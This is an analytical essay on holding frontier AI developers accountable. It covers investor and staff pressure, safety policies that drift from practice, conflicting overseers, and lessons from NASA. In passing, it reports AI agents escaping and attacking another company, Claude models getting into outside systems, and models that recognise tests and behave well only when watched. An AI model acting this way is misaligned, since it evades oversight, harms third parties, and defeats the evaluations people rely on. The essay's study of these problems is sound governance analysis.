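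American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose material risks, and investors can sue over misleading statements. The law could therefore expose false claims about safety, but it protects investors' money rather than the public. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 lists among its risks about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The filing also shows that quarterly growth had slowed from about 144% to about 47%. These figures give investors good reason to worry about delays in releasing a model.

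Evidence that investors react to safety failures is scarce. Nolan and Kahn's article about Google's missing model card appeared on the day President Trump paused most of his new tariffs and the S&P 500 rose by 9.5%, so any reaction to it would have been invisible. The investors Axios quoted about the June restrictions complained about the government's intervention, not the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. According to the Straits Times, investor pressure has also helped keep Anthropic's voluntary wait at 14 days.

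### Employees

Employees can complete the first three steps before the company publishes anything, and they are hard to replace. They can complain to officials in confidence and can also put pressure on the company openly.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Staff pressure was well suited to this dispute because it targeted a single, visible contract that Google could give up without losing much. In February 2025 Google removed the promise, and the Future of Life Institute describes a similar reversal at several developers that once banned military uses of their models. A policy won by staff pressure may therefore be dropped once the pressure ends.

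OpenAI changed a policy even faster in May 2024, after journalists revealed that it had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign. Within days OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the obligation. Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling future AI systems, resigned the same month and said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". That complaint was much harder to settle with one announcement. Resignations can also weaken the pressure on a company, because the most worried employees are no longer there to object to the next launch.

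In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used their power against the company's own board. The board had dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

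In Bovens's terms, the board was a forum that had judged an actor, Altman, and the staff punished the board for its judgment. They did so partly because the board had explained very little and many of them trusted Altman. But they were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal had put that sale in doubt. Their threat of mass resignation was a stronger sanction than any regulator has yet imposed on an AI developer, and it removed a check on the company's management.

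By contrast, in the letter *Pacing the Frontier* of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Many of these employees presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so their support is better evidence of concern than a statement from people with no financial stake.

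Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. The title of his November essay used a phrase from the letter. The letter may have made it easier for chief executives to speak, but Amodei had already argued in June for a power to block unsafe models. The signatories addressed the government and did not threaten to leave, so an employer could praise the letter and go on as before. Asking for a rule that binds every company was reasonable, but it left officials to impose any sanction.

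### Which risks the chain can reach

| Risk | Who finds out | Who can make the company pay | Where the chain tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that misleads its users | Users, often quickly | Customers | Rival products may be no better |
| A late or thin safety report | Researchers and journalists | The press and business customers | The company publishes more but tests no more |
| An agent that attacks another company | The victim, if it can trace the attack | The victim and worried customers | Nobody outside notices, or nobody identifies the developer |
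| Dangerous use inside the company | Staff | Staff | Staff fear dismissal or gain from speed |
| A model that helps someone make a biological weapon | Specialists who read the test results | Hardly anyone before an attack | Customers benefit from the model and bear little of the risk |

Informal sanctions work best against harms that are frequent, visible and suffered by customers who can switch to a competitor. A company also has time to learn from such harms. Los Angeles inspected its restaurants about twice a year, so an owner who lost an A grade could clean the kitchen and earn it back. A developer might likewise improve a chatbot after complaints about its bad advice.

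To prevent a rare catastrophe, people have to act on the information before anyone is hurt. Specialists could persuade a few large customers to refuse a model until its developer fixed the safeguards. This would work best if the customers were governments or companies whose business the developer could not do without. But organising a refusal would take time. Google published a short model card after 22 days of criticism, whereas in the invented case the test results appear only on the morning of the launch.

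## When safety disclosure becomes a ritual

Specialists who urge customers to refuse a model rely largely on what its developer has published. If the developer ignores its own policy, or carries it out using tests that can't detect the danger, the specialists will be misled. Sociologists call both problems decoupling, and have studied them since the 1970s, mostly in schools, hospitals and large companies.

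### Policies adopted for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organisations have so many departments, programmes and written procedures that hardly affect their daily work. The usual explanation was efficiency, but Meyer and Rowan argued that people also come to see certain structures as the mark of a proper organisation. A company with a safety department looks responsible, which helps it attract money, staff and official goodwill whether or not the department prevents accidents.

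General rules often fit particular cases badly, and checking closely whether people follow them would produce a public record of failures. Organisations therefore tend to keep their formal structure separate from their daily work, which can happen without anyone lying. Managers leave practical decisions to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid measuring results. Inspections become ceremonies, often with the help of outsiders who would rather assume that everyone is competent.

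Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. It is much harder to tell whether a school has taught its pupils well than for a buyer to inspect a car. A frontier model's safety is harder still to judge, because useless safeguards and excellent ones leave the same record until someone attempts an attack.

Auditing may not prevent safety disclosure from becoming a ritual. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1997) examined the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s and argued that auditors often check an organisation's system of control instead of the work itself. For example, a hospital's auditor might check that staff fill in a form after every surgical error but not whether surgery has improved, which gives the hospital a reason to get better at filling in forms.

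In its 2025 framework, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The audits Illinois will require are similarly limited, since auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own framework.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two gaps that earlier writers had often treated as one. In a policy–practice gap, an organisation does not do what its policy requires. In a means–ends gap, it does what the policy requires but still fails to achieve the policy's purpose. They argued that growing demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to align their practice with their policies. This makes the means–ends gap more important, because a company can spend a lot of money following a procedure without protecting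 anyone.

Suppose the company in the invented case had promised two weeks of outside testing before any release. Stopping after three days would be a policy–practice gap. If the testers worked the full two weeks but tried only attacks the model had already learned to refuse, that would be a means–ends gap. The company would have kept its promise, so the Attorney General would have no breach to cite.

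### Departures from published promises

xAI offers one of the clearest examples of a policy–practice gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that the company released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. The thresholds were only ever in a draft, so xAI did not strictly break them, but it dropped them just as they began to matter. It published no account of what it had changed or why.

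In its first framework, from 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and promised to define level 4 before going ahead with a level 3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards in May 2025 without having defined level 4. Anthropic had by then changed the promise in a revised version of the framework. Its web page listing the versions didn't highlight this change, though a marked-up copy linked from the page discussed it, as Obsolete acknowledged after hearing from the company. A determined reader could have found the change, but most customers would not have known to look for it.

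OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog, disagree about which safeguards OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project argued that a model with high cybersecurity risk needed safeguards against acting on its own in harmful ways, and that OpenAI had launched without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied any violation. The company said it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. If the wording allows both readings, nobody could have used the framework to predict what OpenAI would do.

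Promises about internal use are harder to check. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". This is a gap between policy and practice only where a company had promised such safeguards, and outsiders can rarely check whether it kept its promise. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, found that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks were still limited and that there were no standard audits.

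The preceding edition's second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had done best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict this, because outsiders can look for a watermark but can't inspect a company's security. But companies also have good reasons to keep their security secret, so some may have done more than they disclosed.

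### How frameworks change

A company can also close the gap between its policy and its practice by weakening the policy. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, a threshold, the strength of an obligation or what happens after a test result. Excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

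Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn of each change and its direction. In the eight revisions with such an account, the reader would have missed 64% of the changes. The figure falls to 30% if it is enough for the account to mention the general kind of commitment that changed. Companies failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly by AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

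Zhu considers two explanations. The first is that large organisations may lose track of details, because the people who write the summary know only the changes they intended. That would explain why summaries are incomplete, but not why they leave out bad news more often than good. The second, decoupling, does explain the difference, though Zhu draws no conclusion about anyone's motives. The figures depend on fine judgements. Zhu was the only human coder, and the AI models that repeated the coding often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change.

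### Scoring the documents

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. They also give the score a company would get if it adopted the AI industry's best practice on every criterion.

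| Area | Median | Highest company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is measured against old ones. But the last column shows that companies could do much better by copying one another, especially on governance, where they can borrow methods that banks and power stations have used for decades. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most kept a lot of discretion at important moments, using phrases such as "may consider" where a reader would want to know whether the company will stop.

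Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good or whether staff followed it, so a careful company that writes little could score below a careless one that writes a lot. SaferAI had helped write the framework that came third, which belongs to the Emirati company G42. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score.

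Other scoring projects have the same weakness. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores how openly companies report changes to models already on sale, and warns that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. When the Future of Life Institute graded companies, it had to assume that their official reports were truthful. Scores are most useful for showing what a company has failed to promise, but checking whether it keeps its promises requires someone with access to its records.

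### Tests that miss the danger

Even a company that runs every test it promised may learn little if the model behaves differently when tested. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues asked AI models to tell transcripts of tests from those from real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people, and models have become far more capable since then.

Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 1% of real tasks of a certain kind. If a company gives it 1,000 such tasks as a test and the model can't tell them from real tasks, the testers should see about ten dangerous actions and are almost certain to see at least one. But suppose the model recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in all of those. The testers would then see an average of 0.5 dangerous actions, with a 61% chance of seeing none. If they see none, the company could truthfully report 1,000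 tests with no failures, and an auditor who checked the records would find nothing wrong with them.

Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but this works only if the reasoning is legible and reflects what the model is doing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) scores what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about this on five indicators. It notes that OpenAI reported a marked decline in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and that Anthropic defines some of the measures differently, which makes the companies hard to compare. Two of the paper's authors assigned the scores on a 1-to-5 scale with only the endpoints defined, so small differences mean little. The paper calls for evaluators with deeper access to repeat the exercise.

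Tests can also miss a danger that nobody thought of. Nine of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored 10% or less.

The Hugging Face attack may have involved both kinds of decoupling. OpenAI had said it was treating GPT-5.6 as "High" for cybersecurity risk, the lower of two levels in its framework. After the attack, experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI lacked some of the safeguards it needed, which would be a policy–practice gap. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that OpenAI must explain how the threshold for "Critical", the higher level, works if it doesn't cover a model that escapes and attacks another company. If he is right, OpenAI failed to recognise the danger when it assessed the model, and complying better with the "High" requirements might not have been enough.

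### How ritual can become practice

A policy adopted for show can still change an organisation. The company has to hire people to run the policy, and they may believe in it, or at least come to depend on it for their jobs and standing. The sociologist András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country and found that decoupling, the separation of formal policy from actual practice, helped to undermine itself by changing who worked there. Power (2019) also allows, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, that auditing can add value as well as subvert it.

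Published commitments also give outsiders grounds to challenge a company. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex only because the company had written down what it would do, and California's law had made such promises enforceable the month before. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns, as discussed in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. A purely ceremonial safety policy would not lead to such a decision. But the halt came two months after the Hugging Face attack, and managers may have feared another incident more than a breach of their framework.

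There is also evidence against this hopeful view. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers within weeks of that decision, and the company and the researchers disagree about why. People who run a policy can also conclude that it should be weaker. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's first framework and later defended version 3.0, which dropped the company's unilateral promise to pause. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

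Anthropic explained this change at length, which few companies do. But Zhu found that the explanation did not clearly identify 58 of the revision's 86 material changes. One of those 58 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Ritual disclosure therefore seems more likely to become actual practice where staff can object safely and outsiders can see what has changed, but both conditions are weak at present.

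### Whether penalties and vetoes help

Penalties should reduce gaps between a company's policy and its practice when a promise is precise and someone can detect a breach. They also encourage the company to promise less, or to divide its promises between documents. Since December 2025, Anthropic has published a compliance framework alongside its older policy. Stelling and colleagues judged the older policy more comprehensive. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of the framework, so readers can't check its list of changes against the earlier texts.

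California's law has not obviously made companies more open about revisions to their frameworks. In the revisions Zhu studied, companies failed to identify 60% of material changes before the law took effect and 67% afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made disclosure worse. But the law requires a company to justify a change to its framework without listing every commitment affected, so a general explanation can be enough. Zhu proposes requiring the list. A marked-up copy would meet that requirement, and in the one revision Zhu traced that had such a copy, it showed all five material changes.

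A veto can increase the pressure Karnofsky described. Anthropic's promise to pause was a veto the company imposed on itself, and it gave staff a reason to find that a model was below the threshold. If an agency's approval required the same finding, a release worth $2 billion might depend on it. An agency that relied on the company's own tests would probably receive more careful paperwork and more favourable results. It would do better to run the tests itself, or choose who runs them, and to keep some of them secret.

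Strict rules can also widen the means–ends gap. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, discuss Frank Wijen's argument about environmental and social standards. He argues that where causes and effects are hard to observe, uniform rules with strong incentives may improve compliance but worsen results, because they leave less room to adapt to each case. An AI law that prescribed one test in detail could have this effect once models had learned to recognise the test. Every company would run it, and the agency would approve dangerous models, believing it had done its job.

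The right response also depends on why a company's practice differs from what it discloses. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinationals and found that companies under the same pressures departed from their stated policies for different reasons. Some managers pretended to comply, taking advantage of how little outsiders knew. Others were muddling through with no plan to deceive. Penalties and inspections suit companies that pretend. A company that is muddling through may need clearer requirements or better tests, and a fine could mostly improve its documentation without resolving its confusion.

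To detect a means–ends gap, officials need evidence of whether the tests work. They could secretly give testers a model that its developers had trained to misbehave in a known way, and see whether the testers noticed. In the hypothetical case, an agency that did this before the launch might learn that testers found the planted fault only half the time in two weeks of testing. It could then demand better tests even if the company had fully followed its framework.

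## Several overseers with different demands

An agency that assesses the evaluators would join the many bodies that oversee the same few companies. A frontier developer may already have to satisfy its own safety committee, a state attorney general, the European Commission, evaluators working in its offices, and the White House. Even if each demand is reasonable, the company may be unable to meet them all.

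### Four types of accountability

*Accountability in the Public Sector* (Romzek and Dubnick, 1987) classifies the ways American public agencies answer for what they do. It groups them by whether control comes from inside or outside the organisation and by how much discretion that control leaves.

| | Control from inside the organisation | Control from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | Bureaucratic: staff follow their superiors' orders and internal rules | Legal: the organisation obeys laws, contracts and court orders |
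| Loose | Professional: superiors defer to experts | Political: the organisation responds to people whose support it needs |

A hospital has all four kinds of accountability. Porters follow the manager's rota, and surgeons decide how to operate and answer mainly to other surgeons. The hospital obeys hygiene law because an inspector enforces it, and it may keep a ward open because voters protested. The scheme is broader than Bovens's definition because it includes orders and rules given in advance, which he would call control.

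### The Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and the senior officials who approved the launch never heard of the objection.

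The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, concentrated on technical and managerial causes. Romzek and Dubnick thought this too narrow, and looked at what politicians and the public expected of NASA. In the 1960s the agency had relied largely on its engineers' judgement. Later it needed to keep political support for the shuttle, which it had promised would fly cheaply and often, and it put more decisions through a formal chain of command. They argue that this pursuit of political and bureaucratic accountability distracted NASA from its professional standards, which had been its strength. The managers were responding to legitimate demands, which makes the problem harder to fix. Romzek and Dubnick warned that the reforms after the accident moved NASA even further from its 1960s approach and were as likely to make things worse as better.

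In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way home, killing seven more people. Insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. The Board found it hard to understand how NASA had missed this trend after Challenger. It also told the White House and Congress to recognise the part their own decisions had played, which supports Romzek and Dubnick's view.

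In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997) argues that engineers and managers had both come to accept damaged seals as normal before the Challenger accident, because earlier shuttles had flown with them and returned safely. She disputes the common view that managers gave in to schedule pressure and broke safety rules. If she is right, deferring to the engineers would have helped less than Romzek and Dubnick imply, since engineers had approved those earlier flights. The two explanations are partly compatible, because pressure for frequent flights can give everyone a reason to treat a warning sign as routine.

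AI engineers could make the same mistake. After seeing dozens of harmless escapes, they may stop treating escapes as warnings. California alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

### The overseers of an AI developer

Romzek and Dubnick wrote about public agencies, but their types also fit the overseers of a company.

| Type | Overseers | Demand an explanation | Punish | Block |
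|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | Managers, the board, internal safety committees | Yes, from staff | Dismissal or a lost promotion | Yes, before or after launch |
| Legal | Courts, attorneys general, the European Commission | Subpoenas and formal requests | Fines and damages | Injunctions; in the EU, recalls and urgent orders |
| Professional | Technical peers, outside researchers, evaluators | Only as far as the company allows | Damage to reputation | No |
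| Political | Legislators, voters, the White House | Hearings and public questions | Mostly by changing the law or withholding contracts | Rarely by formal right, though the White House has done it in practice |

Managers have all three powers over their own staff and can stop a launch faster than anyone else, but they also have the most to gain from going ahead. Evaluators may understand the danger well but can only publish and persuade. Outside evaluators only partly fit the professional type, because they don't work for the developer, but like NASA's engineers they depend on others to take their advice. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could end it. American government testing also rests on agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps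 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had updated theirs.

The White House is the hardest overseer to classify. Its officials are politicians, who in this scheme exercise loose control, but in June 2026 the administration used export controls to shut down two models. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some officials had wanted much less control, and in May they were pushing for the government to see new models first without the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Even a single government can make conflicting demands. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply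 chain risk while the White House was looking for ways round the label.

The Challenger argument suggests that more legal and political oversight of AI could leave less room for technical judgement. In the invented case, managers might spend most of the last week on whether the launch complies with the framework and how Washington will react, and very little on whether the refusals will hold. Overseers may also change their standard after a failure. *Cross pressures of accountability* (Romzek and Ingraham, 2000) studies the 1996 crash of an Air Force plane carrying the US Commerce Secretary, and describes a gap between what management reforms lead officials to expect and how accountability works in practice. Likewise, a court could judge a developer by the letter of its framework even though the law had encouraged it to design its own safeguards.

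But leaving decisions to AI companies' own engineers would not recreate the conditions at NASA in the 1960s, because many AI researchers would profit from an early launch, while NASA's engineers owned no shares in the agency. The safety staff in the invented case need someone outside the company to take their side.

### Multiple accountabilities disorder

Overseers can also disagree because they mean different things by accountability. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, distinguishes five meanings, which amount to five questions about an organisation:

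- **Transparency:** did it reveal the facts about its performance?
- **Liability:** did it face consequences for that performance?
- **Controllability:** did it do what those in charge of it wanted?
- **Responsibility:** did it follow the rules?
- **Responsiveness:** did it meet the needs and demands of the people it serves?

An organisation can do well on one kind of accountability and badly on another. A company that obeys a secret government order is controllable but hardly transparent. An organisation that tries to be accountable in every sense may satisfy nobody. Koppell argues that such conflicting expectations make organisations worse at their work, and calls the condition "multiple accountabilities disorder".

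His example is ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which administers the internet's address directory. It began in 1998 as a private nonprofit company under an agreement with the US Commerce Department. The department expected some control over it, businesses that sold internet addresses wanted predictable rules, and many internet users thought it should represent them. ICANN let users around the world elect five of its directors in 2000, but decided in 2002 to stop holding such elections.

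The complaints continued, and ICANN responded with more opportunities for public comment, review and participation. Mueller (2009), in *ICANN, Inc*, asks whether participation is enough. The public can normally hold a private corporation to account through its members or shareholders, by buying from a competitor, or through regulators and courts. ICANN had no shareholders and no real competitor, so people who commented on its plans could do little if it ignored them.

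The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, proposed making ICANN answer only to the businesses that run and sell internet addresses, which would have shut out everyone else, including users. NetChoice, a trade association, replied that ICANN's problem was that stakeholders lacked a consistent way to challenge its decisions, not that there were too many of them. This suggests a different diagnosis from Koppell's. An organisation can have many critics without having to answer to any of them, so NetChoice's point is fair even though it was defending its own members' influence.

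### Who tests first

In September 2026 two governments wanted different things from the same AI companies. Politico reported on 24 September that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Politico's sources were a senior official and another unnamed person, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report the next day.

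The senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". But the policy had not always kept British testers out, since the British institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch.

Anthropic had already withheld one model from the institute before launch, releasing Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times's finding that this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no reason. For a time, American organisations had the newest model, while Anthropic had given the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5 and British testers were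 still waiting. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the American request to three more models released on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

In Koppell's terms, the United States wanted controllability and Britain wanted transparency. A company could have provided both by giving the two governments the model at the same time, but the United States wanted to test it first. If each government took 30 days, the longest review period in Trump's June order, testing in turn would take 60 days instead of 30, and a company in a hurry would probably launch before Britain had finished.

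Anthropic did not develop the disorder that Koppell describes, though. It appears to have complied with the government that had shut down its models in June, and the British lost their access. Unlike at ICANN, the conflicting demands damaged the oversight rather than the organization. Losing that access mattered because the institute's testers had previously caught AI agents taking actions nobody had asked for.

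The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with Britain before release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By then, Mythos 5.1 had been in use for nearly six weeks.

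Nobody had a legal right that would have settled the dispute. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) distinguish a participation model, in which the people affected by a decision have the right to hold the powerful to account, from a delegation model, in which that right belongs to those who entrusted them with power. The American official's argument is closer to delegation, since the companies exist under American law. Britain's claim rests on participation, because someone could use an American AI model to attack British hospitals. The claim is strong, but well over a hundred other countries could make it, and no company could submit a model to all of them before release.

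### Publishing and secrecy

Overseers also disagree about how much a company should tell the public. Publication can lead other companies to find problems with their own models. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic reviewed its past evaluations and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. Anthropic might not have done this review if OpenAI had told only a government agency.

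There are also good reasons for secrecy. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw, and publishing the details before anyone had fixed it would have helped attackers. The June order goes much further, because even its threshold for a government preview is classified, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes.

Suppose classified tests show that a model can break into a common type of power-station controller. California would expect the developer's public report to cover the danger, while federal officials would forbid the developer to publish the result. Its law, SB 53, largely avoids a legal contradiction by allowing redactions for national security. Developers have to describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. The developer can obey both governments, but the public doesn't learn the most important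 finding. Letting a state official with a security clearance read the full report would help, because the official could at least check that the developer had removed a real secret rather than something embarrassing.

### State, federal and European duties

Most differences between state, federal and EU law make compliance more expensive but not impossible. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports takes effect in January, and a developer that meets it will usually also meet California's 15-day deadline. The Straits Times reports that in October a federal task force added its own requirement to report security incidents. A developer can send much the same report to all three, though its lawyers will have to check three definitions of an incident.

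Orders about access to models are harder to reconcile. The June directive barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, while EU rules let the Commission's officials, who are foreign nationals, demand access to a model. Anthropic could not have obeyed both at once, and it avoided the conflict only because the directive ended about a month before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

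A developer could avoid such a conflict by not selling the model in Europe, since the EU's rules apply mainly to models on its market. European customers would then go without it, and the Commission would lose much of its power over a model that could still cause harm in Europe.

### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication in government, which reformers usually condemn as waste, can make it more reliable, much as a second engine makes an aeroplane safer. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extends this theory to cover both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and applies it to NASA. An extra check can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, and which one it reduces depends on how the checks are combined.

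In the earlier example of 100 models, one agency approved 2 of the 10 dangerous ones and refused 9 of the 90 safe ones. Now suppose a second agency uses an equally good test and makes its mistakes independently. The table gives the average results.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 2 | 9 |
| Two agencies, and either can refuse | 0.4 | 17.1 |
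| Two agencies, and either can approve | 3.6 | 0.9 |

When either agency can refuse, a dangerous model has to get past both. If a dangerous model does $5 trillion of harm and a wrong refusal costs $50 billion, a single agency's mistakes cost about $10.5 trillion. With two agencies the total falls to about $2.9 trillion, and with three to $1.6 trillion. A fourth would raise the total very slightly, because the extra wrong refusals would cost more than the few additional disasters it prevented.

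Two agencies are more dangerous than one when approval from either is enough, because a company turned down by the strict agency can go to the lenient one. Developers that choose their own auditors can similarly look for a lenient one.

These gains also depend on the agencies making different mistakes. If both give a model the same test and it recognises that test, the second agency adds nothing. American and British testers have sometimes divided the work well. In the summer of 2025 the British institute worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the institute access to internal safety monitors and to versions of its models without guardrails. Meanwhile, other researchers found a way to take over another user's AI agent that worked about half the time. NIST (2025), which houses America's CAISI, says that both OpenAI and Anthropic made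 concrete security improvements after CAISI's work with the British institute.

Several overseers are also harder to capture than one. If a president protected a favoured company, California's attorney general could still sue it, because he answers to different voters. Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, call this the constitutional perspective, in which independent institutions keep one another from abusing power. This protection fails if one overseer can shut another out, as the White House briefly did in September.

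A single overseer may also have too many jobs. Bovens and colleagues describe the boards that oversee Dutch public agencies, which have to stand in for the minister, prevent abuses of power and help managers improve. A study of eight boards found that they mostly acted as friendly advisers and tended to side with managers in disputes with the minister. Managers valued the advice but faced little pressure from anyone. An AI evaluator who wants staff to talk freely and informally would also make a poor prosecutor. Splitting the roles between two bodies helps, though staff may still keep quiet if they think an attorney general could demand the evaluator's notes.

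### When overlap paralyses

Bovens and colleagues list four signs that an organisation has too much accountability. Its overseers take up an extraordinary amount of its time, judge it by many contradictory criteria, set standards far beyond good practice, or encourage it to pursue the wrong goals. Oversight is more likely to defeat its purpose when more of these signs are present.

The last sign is clear among frontier developers, which have reasons to polish their paperwork and promise less. There is less evidence of the others. A company with thousands of staff has enough people to answer several regulators, but the few who understand a dangerous test result may have to explain it to all of them during the week they should be repairing the model. The burden would be much heavier for a start-up. Contradictory criteria are still rare but could become common. For example, the Commission can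 make a company switch off logs of what its evaluators do, while an American security order might require a log of everyone who accesses a model's weights.

Overlap helps most when the overseers only need information, because several bodies can read the same report or test the same model at once. It also helps when they look for different dangers. Overlap is most likely to paralyse a developer when several bodies must approve a model in turn, apply incompatible standards, and have nobody above them to settle disagreements. If five agencies each took 30 days in turn, the developer would wait five months even if none of them objected.

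Governments could reduce the delay without giving up the extra checks. They could test together, accept one another's raw results but reach their own verdicts, and agree in advance who decides when two orders conflict. Emergency stops need a different rule, because waiting for several bodies to agree could take longer than the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted two and a half days. Any one body should be able to impose a short halt, which would lapse unless a second body confirmed it after seeing the evidence.
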